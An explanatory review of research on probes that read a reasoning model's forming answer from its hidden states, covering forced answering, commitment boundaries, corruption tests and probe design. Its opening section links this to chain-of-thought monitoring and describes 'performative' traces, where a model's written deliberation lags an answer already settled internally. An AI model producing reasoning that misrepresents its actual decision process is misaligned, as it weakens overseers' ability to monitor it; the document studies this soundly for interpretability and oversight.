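# Attention probes that read a forming answer from a model's reasoning, and how far they transfer to new tasks

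## Reasoning traces, hidden states and probes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before giving a final answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models, OpenAI had trained its o1 models to work this way by the end of 2024. The strongest open models now do so by default.

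While a model writes its reasoning trace, it computes many internal values that never appear in the text. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of these values as input and predicts something from them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a probe can often predict a model's final answer long before the trace reaches it, especially on easy questions. The rest of the trace may have no effect on an answer that is already settled, or it may still contribute to the model's reasoning in ways that the probe's prediction does not reflect.

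This matters for oversight because developers read traces to check what their systems are doing. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the trace can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and Fortune (2026) lists it among the methods companies currently use to catch unauthorized actions by AI agents. But a position paper published by around forty researchers in July 2025 called it a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety, according to TNW (2026), and Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-6 Astra model showed a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". If an answer forms inside a model well before the text shows any sign of it, someone who reads only the text learns of it late.

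Long traces also cost money. OpenAI bills for the trace even where the user cannot see it (*Reasoning models*). An answer on the company's forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example in which 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens, so the trace accounts for roughly nine tenths of the output charge. In *Exstill*, raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting lengthens its answers on a mathematics competition from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) report in *The Reasoning Tax* that thinking often dominates what users spend on running a model, though all three work for Lenovo, which sells hardware for running models in-house. Some of this spending is wasted on what the field calls overthinking, in which models go on exploring after they have reached a correct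 answer, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the sequence, and the model runs again. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) represents the reasoning trace as tokens s₁ to sₘ, which lead to an answer y. The model generates the trace and the answer in the same way, and only a marker in the text separates them.

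Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers that each modify it. The vector at one token and one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studies Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that has 32 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. A trace of 2,000 tokens in this model therefore produces 64,000 hidden states.

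Layers add to the vector and do not overwrite it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule as:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens. To update a token, attention computes a "query" vector from that token's hidden state and compares it with a "key" vector from each token. It turns these comparisons into weights that sum to one, uses them to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' "value" vectors, and writes the result into the hidden state of the token being updated. In a model that generates text from left to right, later tokens get a weight of zero, so information flows only forward. At the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the hidden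 state of the most recent token.

Later tokens can thus draw on earlier ones in two ways. They can build on the words already in the trace, which are part of the input. Through attention, they can also use the hidden states that the layers computed at earlier tokens. If the hidden states over the question already contain something that points to option B, attention can carry it to the five-hundredth token of the trace even if the model has never written "B". Hidden states also hold more than is needed to predict the next word. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites probing work that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences, factual associations and even the correct answer in cases where the model wrote a false one.

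### What a probe is

Training a probe does not change the language model. Researchers run the model on many questions, save its hidden states, and label each state with what they want to predict, such as the answer letter the model eventually gave. They then fit a classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the hidden state.

The simplest kind, a single-token linear probe, takes the hidden state h of one token at one layer and computes

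p = softmax(Wh + b)

For a question with options A to D, the matrix W has four rows, one per letter. Multiplying W by h and adding the vector b gives four scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. On Qwen3.5-4B, the probe has 4 × 2,560 + 4 = 10,244 parameters, compared with about four billion in the model. An attention probe, the kind Boppana and colleagues use, first pools the hidden states of many tokens.

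Researchers keep probes small so that the probe does not solve the question itself. The text of a question usually determines the right answer, so a classifier with enough capacity could in principle compute that answer from the earliest hidden states. Its success would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the model. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) takes the same concern from neuroscience, where it is called "decoding from the retina". A strong enough decoder might identify objects from activity in the retina, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects.

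Even a small probe can memorise its training questions, so only its score on held-out questions counts. Each question must go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because every token in a trace shares the same final answer. A probe trained on token 100 of a trace could score well on token 101 just by recognising the question. Han and colleagues split their data by item for this reason, and Boppana and colleagues held out 528 questions as a test set.

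With four options, blind guessing is right 25% of the time, and a probe's accuracy means something only by comparison with that chance level. The level is not always exactly 25%. If a model picks one letter more often than the others, a probe that always outputs that letter does a little better while using nothing from the hidden state. (Boppana and colleagues themselves put chance at 28% in one place.) Luck matters too. Han and colleagues measure the distance from chance as

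z = (accuracy − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the chance level and n the number of held-out questions, and they use z = 3 as their screening threshold. For 528 four-option questions the denominator comes to about 1.9 percentage points, so a probe would need to score about 31% to pass.

### Two traces from DeepSeek-R1

Boppana and colleagues give two examples of how an attention probe's output changes, or doesn't, over the course of a reasoning trace. Both traces come from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, answering questions from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The researchers split each trace into steps at its blank lines and plotted the probability that the probe gave to each of the four answer choices.

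One question asks what the term "New World Order" meant, which is mainly a matter of recalling history. The probe gives option B a probability of more than 90% as soon as the prompt ends, before DeepSeek-R1 has written any reasoning. That figure holds steady while the model writes that it needs to "recall the term" and goes through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues judge this trace likely to be "performative", meaning that the model keeps producing what reads as deliberation although its answer has settled internally. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of them work, adds that the term is not an accusation of deception.

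The other question is what Python 3 outputs for `print tuple[0]` when the tuple's first element is 'abcd'. Here too the probe first predicts B, the choice that fits the older Python 2 syntax, and its probability for B climbs to 90% as the model works through the options. At step 38, the model turns to Python 3 and writes that the versions differ. The probe's prediction changes from B to C at about the same point, and the model corrects itself in the text as well. Boppana and colleagues call this genuine reasoning because the written trace and the probe's prediction change together.

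The researchers picked these two traces as illustrations, so the traces cannot show how common either pattern is. The percentages are the probe's forecast of the letter the model will give at the end, not the model's own degree of preference at that moment. In the Python trace, a reader who stopped at 90% for B would have had the wrong final answer. Goodfire also concedes that if only accuracy matters, it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning even when it is already confident.

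### What it means to say that a model "knows" its answer

Boppana and colleagues write that the model "knows" its final answer in the history trace, and Zhang and colleagues use the same verb in their title. Han and colleagues dispute that a successful probe shows the model has made a decision. They point out that just before a model writes the name of any candidate answer, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write that name, whether or not the model ends up choosing that answer. Part of the problem is that "knows" conflates three claims that need different tests.

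The weakest claim is that the answer is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from hidden states on held-out questions. The flat line above 90% in the history trace is evidence of this kind. Barez and colleagues list several ways information can be decodable without the model using it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the hidden states encode which option has the most textbook-like wording, and that the model usually chooses such options. A probe could then predict the final answer quite well from wording alone, before the model had compared the options.

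Claiming that an answer is elicitable, meaning that the model would give it if someone stopped the trace now, goes further than claiming that it is decodable. Forced answering tests elicitability directly by cutting the trace and making the model answer at once. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy case in which the right answer is decodable but the model still fails to give it. The correct label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model always gives label 0 a score of 0 and label 1 a score of Z − 2, so label 1 scores −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The model therefore always chooses label 0 and is wrong in half the cases, even though Z can be read exactly from label 1's score.

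Elicited answers are also ambiguous, because the model may have formed the answer only after its reasoning was cut off. Boppana and colleagues note that the model still makes a few passes through all its layers before it answers, and that it can combine information from all the preceding text during those passes.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the answer, meaning that the rest of its computation depends on the information the probe reads. A probe can't establish this by reading alone, so researchers have to alter the hidden states, by deleting the information or swapping in the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output changes as expected. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such swaps in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, swapping the tokens covering the objects flipped the model's predictions,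 even though probes recovered little about the count. At the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those tokens, but swapping them no longer affected the prediction.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a similar gap in multi-digit addition, where the carry from one column to the next is a known intermediate value. Probes could recover the carries from a language model's hidden states. Dalton then tried three ways of changing a carry inside the model, on problems where the change should alter one digit of the sum and leave the others alone. None of them reliably had that effect. This does not show that the model ignores the carries. Dalton cautions that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places, or that the model may represent a carry in a form they could not reach.

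## Choosing what the probe should predict and labelling the data

A probe can only learn what its labels encode, so researchers have to choose a target before training. Suppose a model answers a four-option question whose correct answer is C. It favours B for the first half of its reasoning trace, then switches to D and gives D as its final answer. Researchers have tried four targets for probes on reasoning traces, and each would label this trace differently.

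| Target | Label while the model favours B | Label once it has switched to D |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter finally chosen | D | D |
| Correct answer | C | C |
| Correctness of the intermediate answer | incorrect | incorrect |
| Answer-formation stage | mid-guess | final-guess |

### What each target can reveal

Boppana and colleagues trained their probes to predict the option letter the model finally chooses. This target needs no manual labelling, since the model writes the letter at the end of its output, and it matches the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. They used multiple-choice tests so that the probe only had to pick one of four letters rather than decode the meaning of a free-form answer. The drawback is that the whole trace gets one label, so a probe that outputs B early in the invented trace counts as wrong even though the model favours B at that point. Low accuracy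 early in a trace can therefore mean either that the hidden states contain no readable answer or that they contain a different answer from the model's final one.

*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a LessWrong post, uses the correct answer as the probe's target. Its author gave Gemma-3 27B, an open model from Google, 500 questions from the MMLU-Pro test, each reduced to the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong one. A probe with this target could show that hidden states contain the right answer even when the model gives the wrong one, but it is a worse guide to what the model will answer. Gemma answered 86% of the questions correctly, so the label differed from its answer on about 70 of the 500, and a probe that predicted Gemma's answers perfectly would have scored only 86%.

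The study's probe stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260 tokens, and it reached Gemma's own accuracy only in the last 10. A mismatch on 14% of the questions could not completely hide a clear signal, so the choice of target probably doesn't explain this late rise. The probe's design might explain it, because the probe read one token at a time.

Zhang and colleagues chose to predict whether a model's intermediate answers are correct. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a keyword such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new approach. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then found the intermediate answer in each chunk and checked it against the true one. This target suits open-ended mathematics, which has no fixed list of options, and it bears directly on whether a model could safely stop reasoning. But in the invented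 trace both B and D are incorrect, so a probe trained this way could not distinguish an answer the model is about to abandon from one it will keep.

Most intermediate answers from a strong model are correct, so a probe that always outputs "correct" would look accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore weighted the two classes differently in training and reported ROC-AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. They also labelled earlier paragraphs by whether the upcoming answer was correct. On an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy peaked at 79% and was only 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a chunk. Some of that early accuracy may reflect how hard the question is, which the hidden states could encode before the model has worked anything out.

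Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) introduced the answer-formation stage as a target in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They label each sentence of a trace as no-guess if the model has no firm answer yet, mid-guess if it has one that it will later drop, or final-guess if it has the one it will finally give. The labels don't depend on what the answer is, so a single probe can run on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Unlike the other three targets, the stage directly shows whether the answer has settled, but it doesn't show what the answer is.

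This label also takes the most work to produce, because nobody can identify it from the text alone. Words that signal doubt are little help. Scalena and colleagues found that about 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences begin with "but", at similar rates before and after the answer stabilises. They had to interrupt the model at a given sentence and make it answer to learn which stage that sentence belonged to.

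### Forced answering

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) applies forced answering at every step of a trace, an approach inspired by a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues. At each step, the researcher cuts the trace, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning section, adds a few words that introduce an answer, and lets the model continue. This gives a sequence of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the model's answer with no reasoning and Aₙ is its answer after the full trace.

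For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues follow the end marker with the start of a JSON record (a standard data format), stopping where the answer letter belongs. They chose this wording because it most often led the model to produce a letter immediately. They then take the model's next-token probabilities for A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to one.

Forced answering worked less well on the smaller models that Boppana and colleagues tried, Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, probes predicted the final answer much better than forced answering did. For the 14- and 32-billion versions, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the trace, when the final answer should be getting clearer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that ending the reasoning abruptly puts a small model in a situation unlike its normal output.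 It may then give a plausible answer based on whatever it was computing at the time. Scalena and colleagues label three models in the same size range, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B, so their labels could be unreliable for the same reason.

### How Scalena and colleagues label a trace

They sampled several traces per question from four tests: MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science in multiple-choice form). For each trace the procedure is:

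1. Split the trace into n sentences at the closing punctuation.
2. For every i from 0 to n, keep the question and the first i sentences and delete the rest.
3. Add the marker that ends the reasoning section and a suffix that forces an answer. For mathematics and multiple choice, this reads "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by the opening of a LaTeX box.
4. Let the model continue, always taking its most probable next token, and read off the answer Âᵢ.
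5. Check whether Âᵢ is equivalent to the full-trace answer Âₙ. A program handles the algebra, so that 3/2 and 1.5 count as the same.
6. Record the model's confidence pᵢ, which is the probability of the first token of an answer, and set the threshold τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀), halfway between the confidence with no reasoning and with all of it.
7. Assign the stage. A sentence is a no-guess if pᵢ ≤ τ. If pᵢ > τ, it is a final-guess when Âᵢ matches Âₙ and a mid-guess when it does not.
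8. Find the sentence with the largest jump pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. This is the commitment boundary, written i*.

The comparison in step 5 is with the model's own final answer, not the official solution, because the aim is to find when the answer stabilises, whether or not it is right.

Take an invented trace of five sentences that ends in D, and suppose this time that D is correct. Forced answering might give these values:

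| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Confidence in that answer | Confidence in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1 | B | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | B | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 3 | B | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | D | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | D | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The main text of the paper defines pᵢ as the model's confidence in its top answer, whichever that is, as a proxy for its "commitment to any answer". With that definition, τ = 0.35 + ½(0.95 − 0.35) = 0.65. Sentences 1 and 3 are no-guesses, sentence 2 is a mid-guess, and sentences 4 and 5 are final-guesses. These labels look sensible, but the boundary does not, because the jumps are 0.05, 0.45, −0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and the largest is at sentence 2, where the model would have answered B.

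An appendix to the same paper treats pᵢ as the confidence in the final answer, which here means the column for D. The jumps are then 0, −0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.15, and the boundary moves to sentence 4, where one would expect it, but the stages are now wrong. The threshold becomes 0.55, and sentence 2, with a confidence of 0.05 in D, becomes a no-guess. No sentence in this trace could be a mid-guess, because an answer with a probability above 0.55 is always the model's top answer. The confidence in the final answer therefore works only for finding the boundary, and labelling the stages requires the confidence in any answer.

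This matters more in practice if models often make confident wrong guesses. Scalena and colleagues report mid-guesses with an average probability of 0.69 for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, which fits the definition in the main text. They also report that on AIME 2025 the text up to the boundary always reproduced gpt-oss-20b's final answer, so the boundary did not land on a wrong guess there. But gpt-oss-20b makes very few mid-guesses on that test, so the two definitions would seldom disagree. ZebraLogic would be a harder check because mid-guesses are common there even with a stricter threshold.

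### Where the boundary falls

The evidence for a sudden change comes from the shape of the confidence curve. Finding a boundary is not enough, because every trace has a largest jump, even one in which confidence rises evenly. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, Scalena and colleagues rescaled each trace so that 0 is the confidence without reasoning and 1 is the confidence after the full trace. Most sentences then lie close to 0 or 1. Across 3,119 traces, the largest jump in a trace is typically 4.6 times the second largest.

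The boundary's position varies widely between models. For gemma-4-26B it often comes after 13–23% of the tokens in the trace, depending on the test, and for gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the task. Boppana and colleagues had emphasized difficulty, with answers coming early on easy questions and later on hard ones. The two accounts may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces with at least one mid-guess are more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens against 306).

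They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. They limit this claim to the answer that the suffix elicits. The later text might still help the model calibrate its confidence or handle follow-up questions.

### Which traces drop out

Scalena and colleagues calculate these figures after discarding every trace where the model answers correctly without any reasoning. That removes the easy questions on which early answers are most likely, such as Boppana and colleagues' question about the "New World Order". There may be many such questions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which is about predicting future events, answers forced without reasoning matched the model's usual answer on 67% of test questions. Including the discarded traces would probably make the average boundary earlier. The comparison between models is also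 less reliable than it looks, because each model's own answers determine which questions it is measured on.

A further filter keeps only traces in which the model's confidence in the correct answer rises by at least 0.5. Taken literally, this excludes almost every trace that ends in a wrong answer, since the correct answer must finish with a probability of at least 0.5. Nearly all final-guesses would then be right and nearly all mid-guesses wrong. A probe trained on these labels could do well by detecting correctness, as Zhang and colleagues' probe does, without detecting whether the answer has settled. A later experiment does not entirely fit this reading, because the paper reports 80% accuracy on full MATH-500 traces, which suggests that some wrong answers got through. Scoring the probe separately on traces that settle on a wrong answer would show whether it detects correctness or settling.

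Scalena and colleagues also drop traces in which two different answers begin with the same token. If the final answer is 49 and the model writes it as "4" followed by "9", a high probability for "4" could equally reflect an answer of 420. This removes about 9% of traces overall, but 51 of gemma-4-26B's 90 traces on AIME 2025, so Gemma's boundary on that test is based on few examples.

### What the suffix adds

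Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the suffix is a "soft intervention", because it pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept deliberating. The threshold τ partly protects against this by counting low-confidence answers as no-guesses. They varied τ between 30% and 70% of the way from p₀ to pₙ. A higher threshold always left fewer mid-guesses, and they judge their conclusions robust to the choice.

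The wording of the suffix seems to matter little at the end of a trace. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four wordings, one of them almost identical to Scalena and colleagues', on six models with 25 questions per model. Accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 67.3% to 68.7%, and on ZebraLogic it was 93.3% with all four. But these were complete traces, which usually contain an answer that the model only has to copy. Stage labels depend on traces cut off in the middle, where the model has less reasoning to draw on and the wording could have more influence.

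Half-finished calculations pose a more basic difficulty. Scalena and colleagues mention that gemma-4-26B produces 21 as an intermediate guess where it expresses its final answer as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. If we stop the model at 21 and ask for a final answer, it may well give 21. We would then label 21 as an intermediate guess, although it may have been only a step in the sum.

They also found that when gpt-oss-20b solves the same MATH-500 problem several times, its traces share most of their mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes it unlikely that mid-guesses are random noise, but it doesn't show that they are rival answers, since separate solutions to the same problem would pass through the same partial results.

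### The number-corruption test

Cutting a trace short shows that the text up to the boundary is enough to produce the final answer. Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text before the boundary affects the answer differently from the text after it. They shifted some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces up or down, each by a random amount between 1 and 5, then forced an answer and checked whether it still matched the original.

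In the "before" condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers in it. With 20% of the numbers changed, 61% of answers survived, and with 50% changed, 27% did. In the "after" condition, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. At the same two corruption rates, 95% and 72% of answers survived.

The gap is large, but the two conditions differ in more than where the damage is. In the "after" condition, the earlier text is intact, and the researchers had already established that this text alone yields the final answer. In the "before" condition, they deleted the later text, so the model had no clean copy of anything to use. A fairer comparison would corrupt the numbers before the boundary and keep the rest of the trace.

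The 72% figure is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the text after the boundary has little or no effect. Corrupting half the numbers in that text changed 28% of the answers, even though the earlier text contained everything the model needed to answer. The later text may add nothing when it agrees with the earlier text but still override it when the two conflict.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that corruption tests often measure where the answer is written rather than where the model works it out, which is one reason this could happen. The main experiments use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered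 accuracy by 4 points.

In another experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was wrong and the answer line was correct, but only 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct and the answer line was wrong. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the solution, but in 2% when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. Qwen 2.5-3B also followed a wrong last line in 69% of cases when it had written the preceding reasoning itself.

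Qwen 2.5-3B needed the intermediate steps to reach an answer, so Garcia does not conclude that the reasoning is superfluous. When Garcia interrupted the model after the first step of its own solutions, it could give the correct answer to fewer than 4% of the problems it eventually solved. It relied mainly on the stated result only once it had a finished solution in front of it.

This matters for Scalena and colleagues' test because a model often restates its answer while it checks its work. If the corruption alters one of those restatements, the model may copy the altered number, and the answer changes for a reason unrelated to the reasoning around it. Copying could also affect the boundary. The first sentence to state the answer would produce a large jump in forced-answer confidence because the suffix leads the model to repeat what it has just read. The jump would then mark when the answer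 appeared in the text, though the model might have settled on it earlier.

It is unclear how far Garcia's result carries over. The effect shrinks in larger models, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line only 1% of the time. Garcia did not test gpt-oss-20b, the model in the corruption test. But Qwen3-14B, which Scalena and colleagues also label, followed the wrong line 48% of the time.

Garcia recommends that any study of this kind confirm that the model needs the reasoning, record where the answer appears in the text, and corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. Scalena and colleagues' filter covers the first of these checks. For the other two, they could repeat both conditions with every explicit statement of the answer removed, and count how often the boundary sentence is the first to state the answer.

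## Building the probe: one token or many

After labeling the data, researchers choose which hidden states the probe reads. The simplest choice is the latest token's hidden state hₜ, which a single-token linear probe turns into probabilities with p = softmax(Whₜ + b). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They note that most probing studies read only the final token, and they mostly do the same, because everything the probe might need has appeared by then and attention could have carried any of it into that token's hidden state.

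The model doesn't have to copy everything it has computed into the hidden state of each later token. If it settles on an answer at token 300 and then writes "the", the hidden state at "the" has to help predict the next word and may hold little information about the answer.

### How an attention probe pools tokens

An attention probe reads many tokens and learns which of them to rely on. Boppana and colleagues take their design from Kantamneni and colleagues and describe it as a learned pooling over one layer's hidden states. In its simplest form, for a trace that has reached token t, such a probe works in four steps:

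1. Give each token j a score sⱼ = q · hⱼ, where q is a learned vector.
2. Turn the scores into weights that sum to one, αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), where k runs over all tokens from 1 to t.
3. Compute a value vector vⱼ = Vhⱼ for each token and take the weighted sum c = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ.
4. Turn the sum into class probabilities, p = softmax(c + b).

The matrix V has one row per option, like W in the linear probe. If the latest token received all the weight, the two probes would be identical.

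This probe uses the same query q for every token of every trace, whereas the model's own attention computes a new query from each token's hidden state. The probe can therefore learn only a general rule about which tokens matter. For a model with 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, q adds only 2,560 parameters to the linear probe's 10,244, however long the trace is.

Here is an invented example with three tokens, two numbers per hidden state and two options, A and B. Training has produced q = (1, 0), and b is zero. V makes a token's value for B equal to the second number in its hidden state, and its value for A equal to the negative of that number.

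| Token | Hidden state | Score | Weight | Value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.042 | −1 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.844 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.114 | −0.5 |

The weighted sum for B is 0.042 × (−1) + 0.844 × 2 + 0.114 × (−0.5) ≈ 1.59, and for A it is −1.59. The softmax of these sums gives B a probability of 96%. A linear probe that applied the same V to token 3 alone would give B 27%, and a plain average of the three tokens would give it 58%.

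Real traces are harder because the attention weight is split among many more tokens. If 1,999 other tokens score 0, a token that scores 3 receives about 1% of the weight, and it would need a score of 7.6 to receive half. Training has to raise the useful tokens' scores far above the rest, and it can fail to do so even when those tokens contain the answer.

### Training on random prefixes

Boppana and colleagues saved the hidden states of every layer at every token and trained a separate probe for each layer. They trained each probe to predict the final answer from prefixes of each training trace, which ran from the start of the trace to a randomly chosen token.

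A probe trained only on complete traces would have learned to rely on the closing lines, where the model usually states its answer. It would have no basis for a prediction at token 200 of a long trace. Random cuts also make input length a less reliable clue. If long traces happened to end in C more often than short ones, a probe trained on complete traces could use length to predict C. Random cuts weaken this clue but don't remove it, because a very long prefix can only come from a long trace.

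Some early prefixes contain no information about the final letter. The training loss on these prefixes is lowest when the probe spreads its probability over the options, so training favors low-confidence predictions early in the reasoning.

At test time, the researchers evaluate the probe at every prefix, which gives a probability curve like the ones for the history and Python questions. This takes little compute for the simple form above. Earlier hidden states do not change as the model writes more, so a program can keep running totals for steps 2 and 3 and update them with each new token.

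### The comparison on DeepSeek-R1

On DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux, the attention probe reached a macro accuracy of 87.98% at layer 32, compared with 31.85% for the single-token linear probe at the same layer. Macro accuracy is the share of positions in a trace at which the probe predicts the right letter, averaged over all questions, so early and late positions count equally. The linear probe rose slightly above chance only in the later layers and towards the very end of a trace. An attention probe trained on random labels stayed at chance.

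Boppana and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 does not maintain its answer at every token. They think the answer changes at particular tokens, which an attention probe can find at any position in the reasoning.

The comparison favours the attention probe in one respect. The researchers tuned the training settings for that probe and reused them for the linear one. Settings make a large difference, as their sweep for the attention probe shows:

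| Learning rate | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 74.94% | 86.13% | 87.98% |
| 0.0001 | 76.19% | 79.15% | 79.48% |
| 0.00001 | 25.52% | 25.53% | 25.49% |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and weight decay pulls them towards zero. All nine rows of the sweep used batches of 64 and 20 passes through the training data. At the lowest learning rate the probe never beat chance, but at a higher rate it reached 88% on the same hidden states. A linear probe tuned with its own sweep might therefore do better than 31.85%.

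It is unlikely to close a gap of 56 points, though. The single-token probe in the LessWrong study of Gemma-3 27B also did badly until near the end of each trace. The attention probe's figure may also be slightly too high, because the sweep reports test accuracy at the best layer and so uses the same 528 questions to choose the settings and to score them. This could plausibly add a point or two.

### Which layers work

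In DeepSeek-R1, attention probes can read the final answer from about layer 20 to layer 60, with a sharp change at layer 20. One would expect this if the early layers are still processing the meaning of the words and have not yet computed anything about the answer.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B fits this pattern less well. Probes work on the later two thirds of its layers, but Boppana and colleagues report that probes on the first few layers also decode the answer with some success. Hidden states in those early layers probably still represent mostly the words themselves, so a probe that pools them could be picking up the answer from the wording of the question or the trace. Its success would then be weak evidence of what the model has computed.

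### A probe for the answer-formation stage

Scalena and colleagues predict the answer-formation stage, and their probe reads fewer hidden states. It takes only the last token of each sentence and considers only the w most recent sentences. Let h̃ᵢ be the hidden state at the end of sentence i after layer normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale. The probe computes:

- αᵢⱼ ∝ exp(w_q · h̃ⱼ), for each sentence j in the window
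- cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_v h̃ⱼ
- zᵢ = ReLU([cᵢ ; W_ℓ h̃ᵢ])
- p = softmax(W_o zᵢ)

The first two lines pool as before, with w_q replacing q. The third line places a second vector, the local term W_ℓh̃ᵢ, beside the pooled one. The local term depends only on the latest sentence. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, and the last line gives probabilities for no-guess, mid-guess and final-guess.

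In a plain attention probe, a token's weight depends on its content, not its place in the trace, so an old sentence that strongly suggested a mid-guess can keep its weight after the model has dropped that answer. This problem matters more for the stage than for the final letter, and the local term solves it by marking the current sentence. The window also helps. Scalena and colleagues chose it because pooling over the whole trace would mix early steps with late ones.

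They describe the stage as "linearly decodable", which is loose because the probe has a ReLU between two learned matrices, making it a small neural network with one hidden layer. It can learn rules that no linear probe can, such as predicting final-guess when exactly one of two features is present. Refitting it without the ReLU would show how much this matters.

Results for a different target suggest that the effect may be modest. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model can still reach the correct answer when a given reasoning step is removed. They averaged the hidden states over the step's tokens and gave the probe all layers at once. Across five models on HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems, linear probes were 75% to 80% accurate, and replacing them with two-layer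 networks raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points.

### The sweep over layers and windows

Scalena and colleagues tried layers at 50%, 80%, 90% and 100% of each model's depth and windows from 8 to 256. They say that the probe fires when it predicts final-guess for two sentences in a row. A detection means that it first fires at or after the commitment boundary, while an early fire comes before it. On held-out MATH-500 questions, they selected these versions:

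| Model | Layer | Window | Detected | Fired early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | last | 256 | 93% | 7% |
| gemma-4-26B | last | 64 | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% of depth | 64 | 95% | 5% |

The paper concludes that later layers carry more information about the boundary, but its results only weakly support this. For gpt-oss-20b with a window of 16, a probe on the last layer detects 90% of boundaries, and one on the layer halfway up detects 89%. For Qwen3-14B, the halfway layer does better, reaching 91% with a window of 128, while no reported probe on the last layer exceeds 85%.

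The best window is also uncertain. At Qwen3-14B's selected layer, detection is 76%, 88%, 84%, 95%, 80% and 78% for windows of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. There is no obvious reason for 64 to do so much better than 32 or 128. The test set is a tenth of MATH-500, only about 50 questions, so the highest of many scores is probably partly luck. Gemma's figures are grounds for the same doubt, since in the paper's main results its probe detects only 62% of the boundaries on MATH-500 and never fires in 25% of traces.

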